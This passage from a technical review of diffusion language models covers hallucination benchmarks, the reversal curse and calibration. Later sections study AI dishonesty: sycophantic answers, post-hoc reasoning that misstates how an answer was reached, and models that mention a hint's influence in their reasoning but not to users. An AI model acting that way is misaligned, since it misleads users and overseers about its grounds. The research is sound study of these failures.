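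Yao's editing scores were also lower than those of Bie and colleagues on 12 of the 16 tests that both reported, probably because the prompts or scoring differed. On the programming test HumanEval+, remasking raised Yao's score from 76.8% to 80.5%, still below the 82.9% that Bie and colleagues had reported with editing. The gain from remasking also depends heavily on the baseline. On CMATH, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, remasking added 5.9 points in *Targeted Remasking*, where editing scored 82.3%, but only 0.1 points in the other paper, where editing scored 92.3%.

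Whether overwriting or remasking works better also depends on what the model has learned. RemeDi learns to find wrong tokens, but its word predictions count towards the training loss only at masked positions. When Yao made it overwrite suspect tokens instead of remasking them, its GSM8K score fell from 86.3% to 67.0%.

### Why a wrong word misleads more than a mask

The main argument for remasking is that a wrong word affects the rest of the draft, because the model uses every visible token to predict the others. A wrong but plausible word can lead to more wrong words, which then make the first one look right when the model checks it again. Replacing the word with a mask breaks this loop because the model can no longer use it to predict the others.

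Yao demonstrated this with the sentence "I went to [X] and visited the [mask] Tower". When X was "France", LLaDA2.1-mini predicted "Eiffel" with a probability of 0.97. When X was also a mask, the probability was still 0.82. When X was "banana", it fell to 0.33, but the model didn't favour any particular wrong answer. When X was "Japan", the model predicted "Tokyo" with a probability of 0.91.

If the writer went to France, "Japan" does much more harm than "banana". A model's own mistakes are mostly like "Japan", so training on random tokens, which are mostly like "banana", prepares it poorly for them. Masking a wrong word removes a false clue, but the model then falls back on whatever is most common. If the writer had really gone to Japan, masking the country would have made the model write "Eiffel" with a probability of 0.82.

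Remasking also rarely changes the token. With a stricter setting, which remasked any token below 90%, Yao found a different token at only 1.2% of the remasked positions. Positions seem to need remasking several times, though. When Yao allowed only one remasking per position, the gain over editing on GSM8K fell from 1.6 points to 0.2. The first remasking may often come too early, before the surrounding words have settled.

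### Wrong words and false claims

Most of these results show that a model can repair its wording, not that it can recognise a false claim. MAUVE and perplexity measure only how much a text resembles other text, and they can mislead even as measures of quality. ProSeCo's samples had a perplexity of 10.9, which is nominally better than the 14.8 of real human text.

A model can fail a benchmark problem even after reasoning correctly. Yao examined the 194 CMATH problems that LLaDA2.1-mini got wrong when using editing. In 155 of them, the model reasoned its way to the right answer and then garbled it, for example by writing 188 instead of 18 or 2 instead of 32. Remasking repaired 92 of these but garbled 30 answers that had been right. The number of reasoning errors fell only from 39 to 38. The repairs are useful, but nearly all of them restored an answer the model had already worked out.

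Wang and colleagues tested correction more directly by replacing 5 to 50 tokens of a real text with random ones and running SCDD for one step. SCDD changed nearly all the random tokens and restored 64% to 69% of them to the original. With 50 random tokens, this cut the text's perplexity from 155 to 26. But with only five, perplexity rose slightly, from 22.0 to 23.8, perhaps because the model also changed some tokens that had been right. The errors in this test were random tokens rather than false statements.

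They also asked GPT-5.4 to rate the factuality of texts by SCDD and GIDD on a scale from 1 to 10. With 1,024 steps, SCDD averaged 2.20 and GIDD 2.07. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are so low that we can learn little from it about whether either model can recognise a falsehood.

A direct test would plant a fluent false claim in a draft, such as the wrong birthplace for a well-known person, and measure how often the model changes it. For comparison, it would need to measure how often the model changes a true claim in the same position, because a model that rewrites everything would also remove falsehoods. It would also need to check separately whether the model knows the fact, as Zhang and colleagues did when they asked GPT-4 about its own false claims in a new session. None of the experiments above ran such a test. PRISM might do badly on one because it learns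 to predict which word the original text contained, so it could score a common misconception higher than the truth.

### An answer that changed, and answers that didn't

In one example, DiffusionGemma comes closer to revising a claim. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. By step 4, its leading answer was 9, with moderate confidence. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning further down the canvas, working out the square roots of 400 and 800. It then changed the answer to 8, with much higher confidence.

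The square root of 400 is 20 and that of 800 is about 28.3, so the eight squares strictly between 400 and 800 are those of 21 to 28. The first answer, nine, is correct if 400, itself a square, is included. The model may have corrected a bad guess or settled on a different reading of "between". The timing suggests that the reasoning led to the change. Editing the reasoning by hand and checking whether the answer changed too would be a stronger test, but Engels and colleagues only observed the drafts.

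DiffusionGemma's design may make this kind of revision easier. When the model is uncertain about an answer, its draft contains a random token in that position, which is more likely to be an unrelated word like "banana" than a plausible wrong answer like "Japan". Meanwhile, self-conditioning preserves the candidate answers.

This doesn't always work. Engels and colleagues also saw the model settle on a wrong answer, and on the words around it, before it had finished reasoning, and then struggle to change the answer. They don't say how often this happened, but describe it as common when the right and wrong answers have different numbers of tokens, because all the following words then have to move. In the squares example, the model first considered a two-digit answer, favouring 12, and had to shift the rest of the text back by one position when it switched to a single digit. But the model sometimes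 kept a wrong answer even when no other words had to move.

They suggest that the model can correct itself only if it stays uncertain enough about the answer until the reasoning has settled. This fits how the sampler works. If the model becomes confident in a wrong answer early, the sampler accepts that answer on every pass, and the model writes its reasoning with the answer already in place, so the reasoning may come to support it. Yao found a small case of the same problem in LLaDA2.1-mini, which still gave the wrong verb "eat" a higher probability than "take" in a sentence about medicine, so the editing rule did not replace it.

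One could test this suggestion by repeatedly putting random tokens in the answer's positions until the rest of the canvas stops changing, then checking whether fewer wrong answers remain.

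## Factual errors, honesty and generation order

Counting DiffusionGemma's wrong answers wouldn't show whether the model is honest. A model can give a wrong answer because it learned something false in training, because it guessed, or despite internally representing the answer as false. The text may look the same in all three cases.

### Four kinds of false statement

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
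| False belief | A model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so however the question is worded. |
| Overstated guess | A model gives 1842 a 30% probability as a botanist's year of birth and spreads the rest over nearby years. It writes "She was born in 1842". |
| Unadmitted ignorance | A user asks about "amlojack organogel", a medicine that doesn't exist. The model describes it as a topical cream. |
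| Insincere statement | A model denies that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon when the question is neutral, but agrees that it is when the user seems to believe it. |

The organogel example comes from tests by Guo and Tan, and the other three are invented. An insincere statement is dishonest, but a false belief stated sincerely is not. Overstating a guess or failing to admit ignorance is dishonest only if the model represents its own uncertainty but writes as though it had none. Establishing this requires evidence about the model's internal state as well as its text.

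The order in which a model writes can't give it a false belief, since models learn their facts in training. But developers train autoregressive and diffusion models differently, which affects which facts each can retrieve.

Generation order could more directly affect whether a model overstates its guesses. In "She was probably born in 1842", a left-to-right model has to write "probably" before the year, although it may already have chosen the year internally. A model that refines a draft could choose the year, assign it a probability of only 30%, and then add the hedge. But in masked diffusion, the program commits the most confident predictions first, so an overconfident guess can become a premise for the rest of the text.

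A model can fail to admit ignorance because of how its answer began. After "Amlojack organogel is a", nearly every likely continuation describes a product, and a left-to-right model can admit ignorance only by contradicting what it has just written. A refining model could replace the opening if its sampler allows that. Training also matters a great deal. *TruthRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning on two left-to-right models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On questions that almost no method could answer, the resulting models made few false claims, while left-to-right models trained by other methods made many.

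Training probably also explains most insincere statements, but generation order could contribute through snowballing. This happens when a model gives a wrong answer early and then supports it with claims that it would otherwise label as false.

### Hallucination in LLaDA and Dream

Guo and Tan compared LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar size and architecture, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights Dream's developers had started from. All four were base models, which have not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The diffusion models took as many steps as there were positions to fill. The tests had three parts:

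- PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, each about a fact in a Wikipedia article. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't refuse.
- LongWiki has 250 requests for longer texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each text into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, recall measures how many supported claims the text makes, up to 32, and F1 combines the two.
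- NonExistentRefusal asks about 2,000 species and medicines with made-up names. A model fails if it treats them as real.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions refused (%) | 28.72 | 21.40 | 18.12 | 26.96 |
| Hallucination rate (%) | 85.94 | 95.13 | 89.06 | 92.54 |
| Short questions answered correctly (%) | 10.30 | 3.92 | 9.06 | 6.04 |
| Long texts, precision | 0.408 | 0.271 | 0.376 | 0.345 |
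| Long texts, recall | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.441 | 0.400 |
| Long texts, F1 | 0.306 | 0.272 | 0.387 | 0.340 |
| Made-up names accepted (%) | 73.35 | 87.10 | 94.05 | 98.50 |

The diffusion models did worse on most measures. LLaDA had slightly higher recall than LLaMA-3 and refused fewer questions, but refusing less was hardly an advantage, because it got fewer than half as many right as LLaMA-3 did. All four models did badly, and the choice of autoregressive model also made a large difference. On made-up names, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 are 21 points apart, while the gaps between the diffusion models and their autoregressive counterparts are 14 and 4 points.

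Guo and Tan then varied the number of denoising steps on the long texts from 128 to 1,024. LLaDA's F1 stayed at about 0.27. Dream's rose with every increase but was still below Qwen2.5's at 1,024 steps. Guo and Tan think Dream improved because its less sequential order lets it benefit from "continuous refinement". But neither model can revise a token it has committed, so the improvement can't come from corrections. A simpler explanation is that Dream had to commit about eight tokens at a time with 128 steps but only one with 1,024, which avoids mismatches between tokens chosen together. If so, adding more steps would help little, because the model can't commit fewer than one token per step.

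Some of the diffusion models' failures were broken text rather than false claims. In an example of premature termination, an answer about an invented medicine broke off after saying that the medicine treats "otototototototitis". In an example of incomplete denoising, the answer was just the syllable "ers" repeated. Guo and Tan think this happens when the model places a nonsensical token late in the text and then generates text to connect the prompt to it. In an example of context intrusion, an answer about the common name of a mushroom turned into a lesson on the area of a triangle.

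Such failures are less misleading than fluent false claims because a reader is more likely to notice them. But they can still count as hallucinations. *DeMTS* (2026), which trains a hallucination detector for diffusion models, labels garbled text as hallucinated. Guo and Tan don't report how much of the difference in hallucination rates comes from broken text, so the gap in false beliefs could be smaller than the gap in the table.

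### Whether generation order explains the gap

These results show that two early diffusion models hallucinated more than their autoregressive counterparts, but are much weaker evidence that generation order caused the difference.

Guo and Tan acknowledge that diffusion training changed the weights Dream took from Qwen2.5 and may have damaged some of the model's knowledge. A comparison in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* suggests that the effect could be large. On MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, Gemma 4 scored 86.3, while the retrained model scored 82.2 when writing left to right and 81.5 when writing by refinement. On MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, the scores were 82.6, 78.8 and 77.6. Retraining lowered the score by about four points on each test and refinement lowered it by only about one more, whereas refinement lowered the score in competition mathematics by 15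 points. These tests don't measure how often a model makes things up in free text, and the report's main results include no test of hallucination, calibration or honesty. An obvious next experiment would be to run Guo and Tan's three tasks on Gemma 4 and on the retrained model in both writing modes.

Guo and Tan also didn't make LLaDA or Dream write strictly from left to right, which would have isolated the effect of order. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the two orders in Dimple, a diffusion model that describes images. When Dimple wrote by diffusion, 19.6% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture. When it wrote left to right, this fell to 16.2%, and its rate of language errors fell from 13.8% to 2.0%. So the diffusion order seems to have made Dimple less accurate. However, another diffusion model, Dream-VL, had the lowest rate of absent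 objects of all the models tested, at 11.7%, compared with 14.0% for the autoregressive Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The test conditions also disadvantaged the diffusion models, which had to fill much longer blocks than in training and couldn't remask or edit tokens. Guo and Tan left models that can edit, such as LLaDA2.1 and RemeDi, to future work, and no later study seems to have run the same comparison on them. The models Guo and Tan tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far behind the strongest diffusion models of late 2026.

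Instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use, gave mixed results. Guo and Tan added two pairs to this comparison. Fast-dLLM v2 is a block diffusion model made from Qwen2.5-7B, and LLaDA2.0-mini is a 16-billion-parameter model made from Ling-mini-2.0. In each cell below, the diffusion model's score comes first.

| Diffusion model / autoregressive model | Hallucination rate (%) | Long texts, F1 | Made-up names accepted (%) |
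|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B / LLaMA-3-8B | 94.8 / 81.2 | 0.218 / 0.430 | 87.1 / 96.3 |
| Dream-7B / Qwen2.5-7B | 93.1 / 86.9 | 0.122 / 0.469 | 48.0 / 79.6 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 / Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 / 86.9 | 0.408 / 0.469 | 78.6 / 79.6 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini / Ling-mini-2.0 | 89.9 / 90.6 | 0.369 / 0.429 | 39.3 / 80.2 |

All four diffusion models still did worse on long texts, but all four were better at rejecting made-up names, the reverse of the result for base models. (LLaDA's 87.1% is exactly the same as for its base version, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

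The better scores don't necessarily mean that these models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Dream often replied that it couldn't provide information on medicines, which would be just as unhelpful if the medicine were real. LLaDA2.0-mini used a stock phrase beginning "As of now, there is no" in 564 of its 1,215 refusals. It doesn't refuse everything, since it refused only 5.9% of the short Wikipedia questions. But Guo and Tan didn't ask it about real but obscure medicines, so their results don't show whether it can distinguish those from invented ones.

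Precision scores can be misleading. Dream's long texts had by far the highest precision, 0.95, because the model refused most requests or wrote almost nothing. Its texts contained 23 claims in total, including one that was true by definition, compared with 13,281 from Qwen2.5.

### The reversal curse

A model with the reversal curse learns a fact in one direction but can't retrieve it in the other. After training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", it can produce the film's title when given Barrington's name, but not her name when given the title. Left-to-right training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from A, but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a model trained only on forward facts doesn't learn the reverse ones.

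Masked diffusion training hides words at random, so it sometimes hides A and leaves B visible. Jeon, Shin and colleagues trained five models on facts stated in one direction and tested them in the other (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of reverse questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | General facts (T-REx) |
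|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, diffusion | 48.3 | 43.7 | 81.5 |
| Dream-7B, diffusion | 50.0 | 54.0 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The diffusion models have a large advantage, though they still did better in the direction they were trained in.

Random masking doesn't fully explain the advantage. It trains the model to fill the gap in "▢ is B", where B comes after the gap, but a reverse question has the form "B is ▢", where B comes before it. Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer with a model that has a single attention layer. In it, a visible token B at position j adds this amount to the score of A at the masked position i:

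$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Y_{A,B} measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of their positions. α_{i,j} measures how much the gap attends to B, which depends on position. Training a model to fill the gap in "▢ is B" with A increases Y_{A,B}. The model can use the same value to complete "B is ▢", as long as the gap attends enough to B. Left-to-right training on "A is B" increases Y_{B,A} instead, which doesn't help the model get from B to A.

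They tested this on small models trained on pairs of letters, always with the lower-case letter first. With ten positions, the diffusion model got 43% of the reversed pairs right, and an autoregressive model got none. As the theory predicts, the diffusion model's accuracy depended on how it encoded position. It scored 12% when the stored value depended on position, and nearly 100% when position only added a fixed amount to the attention scores.

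*DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that diffusion models still have the problem. After training on statements like "A's parent is B", LLaDA correctly answered 92.0% of questions like "Who is A's parent?" but only 46.7% of those like "Who is B's child?". This is close to the parent–child results of Jeon and colleagues, so the two papers differ mainly on whether a score just under 50% counts as a success.

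However, LLaDA also correctly answered only 24.5% of questions like "Whose child is A?", which go in the same direction as the training statements. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from unfamiliar wording rather than direction. He et al. tried masking whole names at once and training on some reversed facts, among other changes, but this raised the 46.7% only to 49.8%.

The reversal curse depends on what a model learns to predict, not on the order in which it writes. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B on texts in which a masked version of each fact came before the full version. The model still wrote from left to right, but it correctly answered 45% of reverse questions about fictional celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When they never masked the name that answered the reverse question,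 accuracy fell to zero.

They also found that the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact. This is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' theory, in which Y_{A,B} and Y_{B,A} are separate numbers. Masked training fills in both entries but doesn't give the model a single understanding of how A and B are related.

Failing to retrieve a fact causes a hallucination only if the model answers anyway. Guo and Tan suggest that the reversal curse contributes to their results, but none of their tasks compares the two directions.

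### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that calibration affects masked diffusion unusually directly, because the sampler uses confidence to choose which tokens to commit. Calibration may also change during generation. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that at later steps the model can be overconfident in text that reads well locally but is inconsistent overall.

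Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, compared the instruction-tuned LLaDA and Dream with LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems, with and without typing errors in the prompt. They defined a diffusion model's confidence in an answer of k tokens as the geometric mean of its confidence in each token at the step when the program committed it:

$$c = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} \kappa_i\right)^{1/k}$$

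This keeps scores high. If a 100-token answer has one token at 0.5 and the rest at 1, its score is 0.993. When the problems contained typos, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%.

LLaDA and LLaMA-3 were both badly overconfident, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 61 and 58 percentage points. LLaDA gave more than 95% confidence to 99.2% of its wrong answers, while LLaMA-3 did so for 2.2%, but this contrast is less important than it looks because LLaMA-3's scores mostly fell below the 95% cutoff.

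Yadav and colleagues therefore focus on ranking, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Clean prompts | Prompts with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| Dream-7B | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.624 | 0.612 |

When prompts contained typing errors, both diffusion models ranked their answers worse than both autoregressive models. But the average gap between the two kinds of model was 0.068 on clean prompts and 0.063 with errors, and the score of LLaMA-3, an autoregressive model, fell the most. These figures don't support Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that noise damages the diffusion models' ranking more. They also caution that the comparison covers only four models and that the two kinds of confidence score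 are not quite the same.

Their most relevant result for honesty is that the internal states of both LLaDA and LLaMA-3 contained information about errors that the models' confidence scores didn't show. A simple classifier trained to predict from LLaDA's internal states whether an answer was right scored 0.665 at ranking the noisy answers, up from 0.575. For LLaMA-3, the same method raised the score from 0.628 to 0.721.

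This is still not a test of honesty, because the scores are calculated from token probabilities and the models never told a user how certain they were. The classifier also helped on only five of 11 benchmarks, so it may often pick up quirks of a dataset rather than a general representation of truth. For practical use, asking LLaDA the same question ten more times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better, with a score of 0.842.

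### Sycophancy and deception

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs rather than answer accurately. There seem to be no published tests of sycophancy or deception in diffusion language models, so it is unknown whether they make more or fewer insincere statements than autoregressive ones.

Work on "truthfulness" in diffusion models doesn't fill this gap. *TRACESTEER* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination by altering a model's internal states, grades an answer as truthful if it agrees with a set of reference answers. Like Guo and Tan's tests, this measures error rather than honesty. A model fails if it sincerely repeats a common misconception, but passes if it gives the reference answer, even if it represents that answer as false.

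To test a model's honesty, researchers must separately establish what the model represents as true. One way is to ask a question neutrally, ask it again after the user has stated a false belief, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer. Even then, the text may not show why the model changed its answer. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the replies identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the three kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal states from layer 14 onwards.

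## Reasons written after the answer is settled

When a user talks a model out of a correct answer, the model may write a careful argument for the new one. The argument can look sound even though it didn't lead the model to its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls reasoning post-hoc if the model's answer was determined before the chain of thought, and calls such an answer pre-committed. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes this from reasoning whose steps don't connect to the question or the answer. Post-hoc reasoning can be harder to notice than disconnected reasoning because it can be coherent.

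Writing reasons after the answer is settled isn't always harmful. A model that remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 and then writes out the addition gives the reader a valid way to check the result. Every line of the working is true, but the working is unfaithful because it falsely suggests that the answer came from it. It is also dishonest if the model internally represents the real source of its answer and presents something else as the grounds.

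This matters in practice because the real source of an answer may be something the reader would object to. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a user's own opinion or information the model should not have used. When a hint changed the answer, the 12 open reasoning models acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies. Keyword searches are crude and short replies leave out a lot, but the gap suggests that models often mention the hint's influence in their reasoning without telling the user.

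### Why the order on the page is not evidence

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. It should contain enough information to determine the answer (sufficiency), it should include everything in the prompt that affected the answer (completeness), and changing it should change the answer (necessity). Post-hoc reasoning fails the necessity condition. Detecting this requires altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, so reading a transcript is not enough.

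The order of the text doesn't help much either, because neither kind of model has to make its decisions in the order they appear on the page. The only case that is clear without an experiment is when an autoregressive model prints its answer before its reasoning. The written reasoning can't have produced that answer because it didn't exist yet. But the reader can only conclude this if they know that the model was autoregressive and had no hidden reasoning beforehand.

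### Answers settled before the reasoning begins

Cox and colleagues looked for pre-committed answers in five autoregressive models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds after the phrase "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded each model's internal state at the colon, before it had written any reasoning. They then averaged the states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no" in 500 training examples, and took the difference:

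$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

On new questions, they measured how closely the state at the colon aligned with the direction w. The probe score below is the probability that a question the model went on to answer "yes" ranked higher on this measure than one it answered "no" (random ranking would give 0.5). The figures are for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Probe score before reasoning |
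|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sports | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict on tasks where reasoning helped least. On logical deduction, prediction scores for the other four models were only 0.69 to 0.78, so these models probably worked out much of the answer while writing their reasoning.

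An answer can be predictable without being settled, so Cox and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers. They added a multiple of w to the model's internal state at every position after the prompt to push it towards the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than adding a random vector of the same length. Sometimes the model then made up facts to support the new answer, once writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

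The invented facts are the most striking result because they show the model changing its reasoning to fit an answer. However, the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its answer, so some of the flips may come from steering those last few words directly. They acknowledge this, and a test that stopped adding the vector before the answer would settle it. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried, although a probe could partly predict its answers.

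A "pre-committed" answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need their own reasoning to reach it. But substituting reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer made every model change its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, where the probes were nearly perfect.

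Removal tests like the one with the ellipsis can also mislead. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But hiding the chain of thought from the final answer affected Qwen3-8B less, so a removal test would rate it as less faithful even though it disclosed the hint's influence more often.

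### Reasoning that continues after the answer is fixed

Larger reasoning models also settle some answers early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B through their reasoning in three ways. They used a probe to predict the answer from the model's internal states, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and had a separate model judge whether the text so far had reached an answer.

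On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the reader could. The researchers compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model settled it. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so harder questions didn't remove the gap there. (The measure compares rates of change, so it would miss a probe that stayed ahead of the reader by a constant amount.)

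Much of the later text was also unnecessary, since stopping when the probe became confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. But some of the deliberation was genuine. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe had detected a large shift in the model's belief about the answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models on seven benchmarks, checking at each step whether the model had committed to the answer internally and whether the answer had appeared in the text. They counted a model as committed once its internal state gave the correct answer a probability above 30%. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were steps where the internal signal had stopped changing but the model went on writing.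 Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, which is better evidence than the timing alone that the answer was already settled. However, the signal tracks only the correct answer, so it shows little about a model that settles early on a wrong one.

That case matters most for honesty, and Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) have some evidence on it in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They took mathematics solutions by small Qwen3 models, restarted the model 50 times from each step, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The model was already likely to reach its eventual wrong answer from the first step in only 1% to 3% of wrong solutions with thinking mode off, and in 12.4% with it on. So these models mostly went wrong along the way, rather than beginning with a wrong answer and arguing for it.

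With thinking mode on, the share of all responses that were likely from the first step to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. The data don't establish this, because every restart included new reasoning. A model that reliably worked out the answer during the response would get the same score as one that already knew it.

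In one example, two steps in a model's reasoning both began by raising the possibility of an error. The first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its answer, and the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. An AI judge that read the text failed to identify the steps that mattered.

### Asking a diffusion model to answer first

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, tested whether a diffusion model can put its answer before its reasoning in the text and still reason before settling on that answer. They gave models the same problems under two instructions, one asking for the reasoning first and the other for the answer first. They call a model order-robust if its accuracy is about the same either way.

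On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), asking for the answer first reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, by about 67% (relative). LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, lost 4% or less. Dream, also a masked diffusion model, lost about 46%, which doesn't fit the abstract's claim that such models lose at most 14%. The researchers suggest that Dream kept some left-to-right behavior from the autoregressive weights it started with. That is plausible, but they tested only one model of each kind.

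To see how LLaDA managed this, Yu and colleagues built ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems. In each, the model has to find three or four numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and put them into a formula. It has to print the answer first, then the reasoning, then a list of the numbers it found. LLaDA filled 256 positions at one token per step. The table shows the average step at which it had committed the whole answer, and the step at which its predictions for the list became almost entirely correct.

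| Formula | Answer committed, forced left to right | Answer committed, free order | List of numbers right, free order | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 | 87 | 99% |
| X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 | 49 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 | 63 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 | 20 | 1% |

When LLaDA could write in any order, it committed harder answers later because it was less confident in them. When it had to write from left to right, it committed the answer at about the same step regardless of the formula.

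Yu and colleagues conclude that the delay lets the model finish its reasoning before it answers, but the table supports this only for the harder formulas. LLaDA commits one token per step and carries nothing else forward, so an answer committed at step 10 can depend on at most nine other tokens. For simple addition, the model's answer was nearly always right, but the model committed it long before it could correctly list the numbers it was adding, so its written account of the sum is post-hoc.

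The delay was long on the hardest formula but brought no benefit, because LLaDA solved only one of the 109 problems. The third formula supports the theory best, because accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to 35% by the end. Even there, correct answers arrived at around step 30 on average, which implies an average of about step 80 for wrong ones. A longer delay was mostly a sign that the model was struggling.

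Commit order also explains only part of LLaDA's advantage over Qwen. On ReasonOrderQA, asking for the answer first lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 69.0% to 57.3% when it could write in any order, a relative loss of 17%. When it had to write from left to right, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 47.2%, a loss of 26%. Qwen's fell from 91.8% to 29.4%, a loss of 68%. So LLaDA lost much less than Qwen even when it had to commit to its answer first. It may use the blank positions after the answer for extra computation, or it may gain less from written reasoning than Qwen does and so lose less when the answer comes first.

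Yu and colleagues found that the effect weakens when the answer is about as easy as the steps leading to it, as with the second formula. The model then can't determine which to commit first, and its accuracy stopped improving after about 20 steps. They also found that the effect weakens in long texts. With 64 positions, LLaDA's predictions contained the right numbers within 4 to 11 steps for every formula, compared with 20 to 87 steps for 256 positions. This is a drawback because harder problems need more room for reasoning.

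A model can settle its answer before its reasoning even when the answer comes last on the page. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) examined responses in this format. On competition mathematics with a short canvas, two LLaDA models committed most of their reasoning after the answer, while Dream usually committed its reasoning first. Dream may stay close to the order of the page, which would also explain its large loss in the answer-first test. But Guo and Tan found that Dream jumped ahead more than LLaDA in the drafts they studied, so the pattern probably depends on the task and the settings.

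### Connectives fitted to a conclusion

*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is much less positive about free order. It compares LLaDA and two similar models writing in free order, where they choose positions by confidence, with the same models writing strictly from left to right. In free order, the models tended to leave words such as "therefore", "thus" and "since" until they had filled in the easier text around them.

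Connectives such as "therefore", "however" and "since" often determine where an argument goes. After "The train leaves at nine", each leads to a different next sentence. A left-to-right model has to choose one while all of them are still possible. A model generating in free order can write the next sentence first, and then usually only one connective fits. Ni and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's prediction when it filled in a connective was much lower in free order than in left-to-right order, although the average over all tokens was about the same. They call this drop entropy degradation.

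They argue that it narrows the range of solutions a model can find. Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. A model that produces varied solutions gains more from extra attempts than one that keeps repeating itself.

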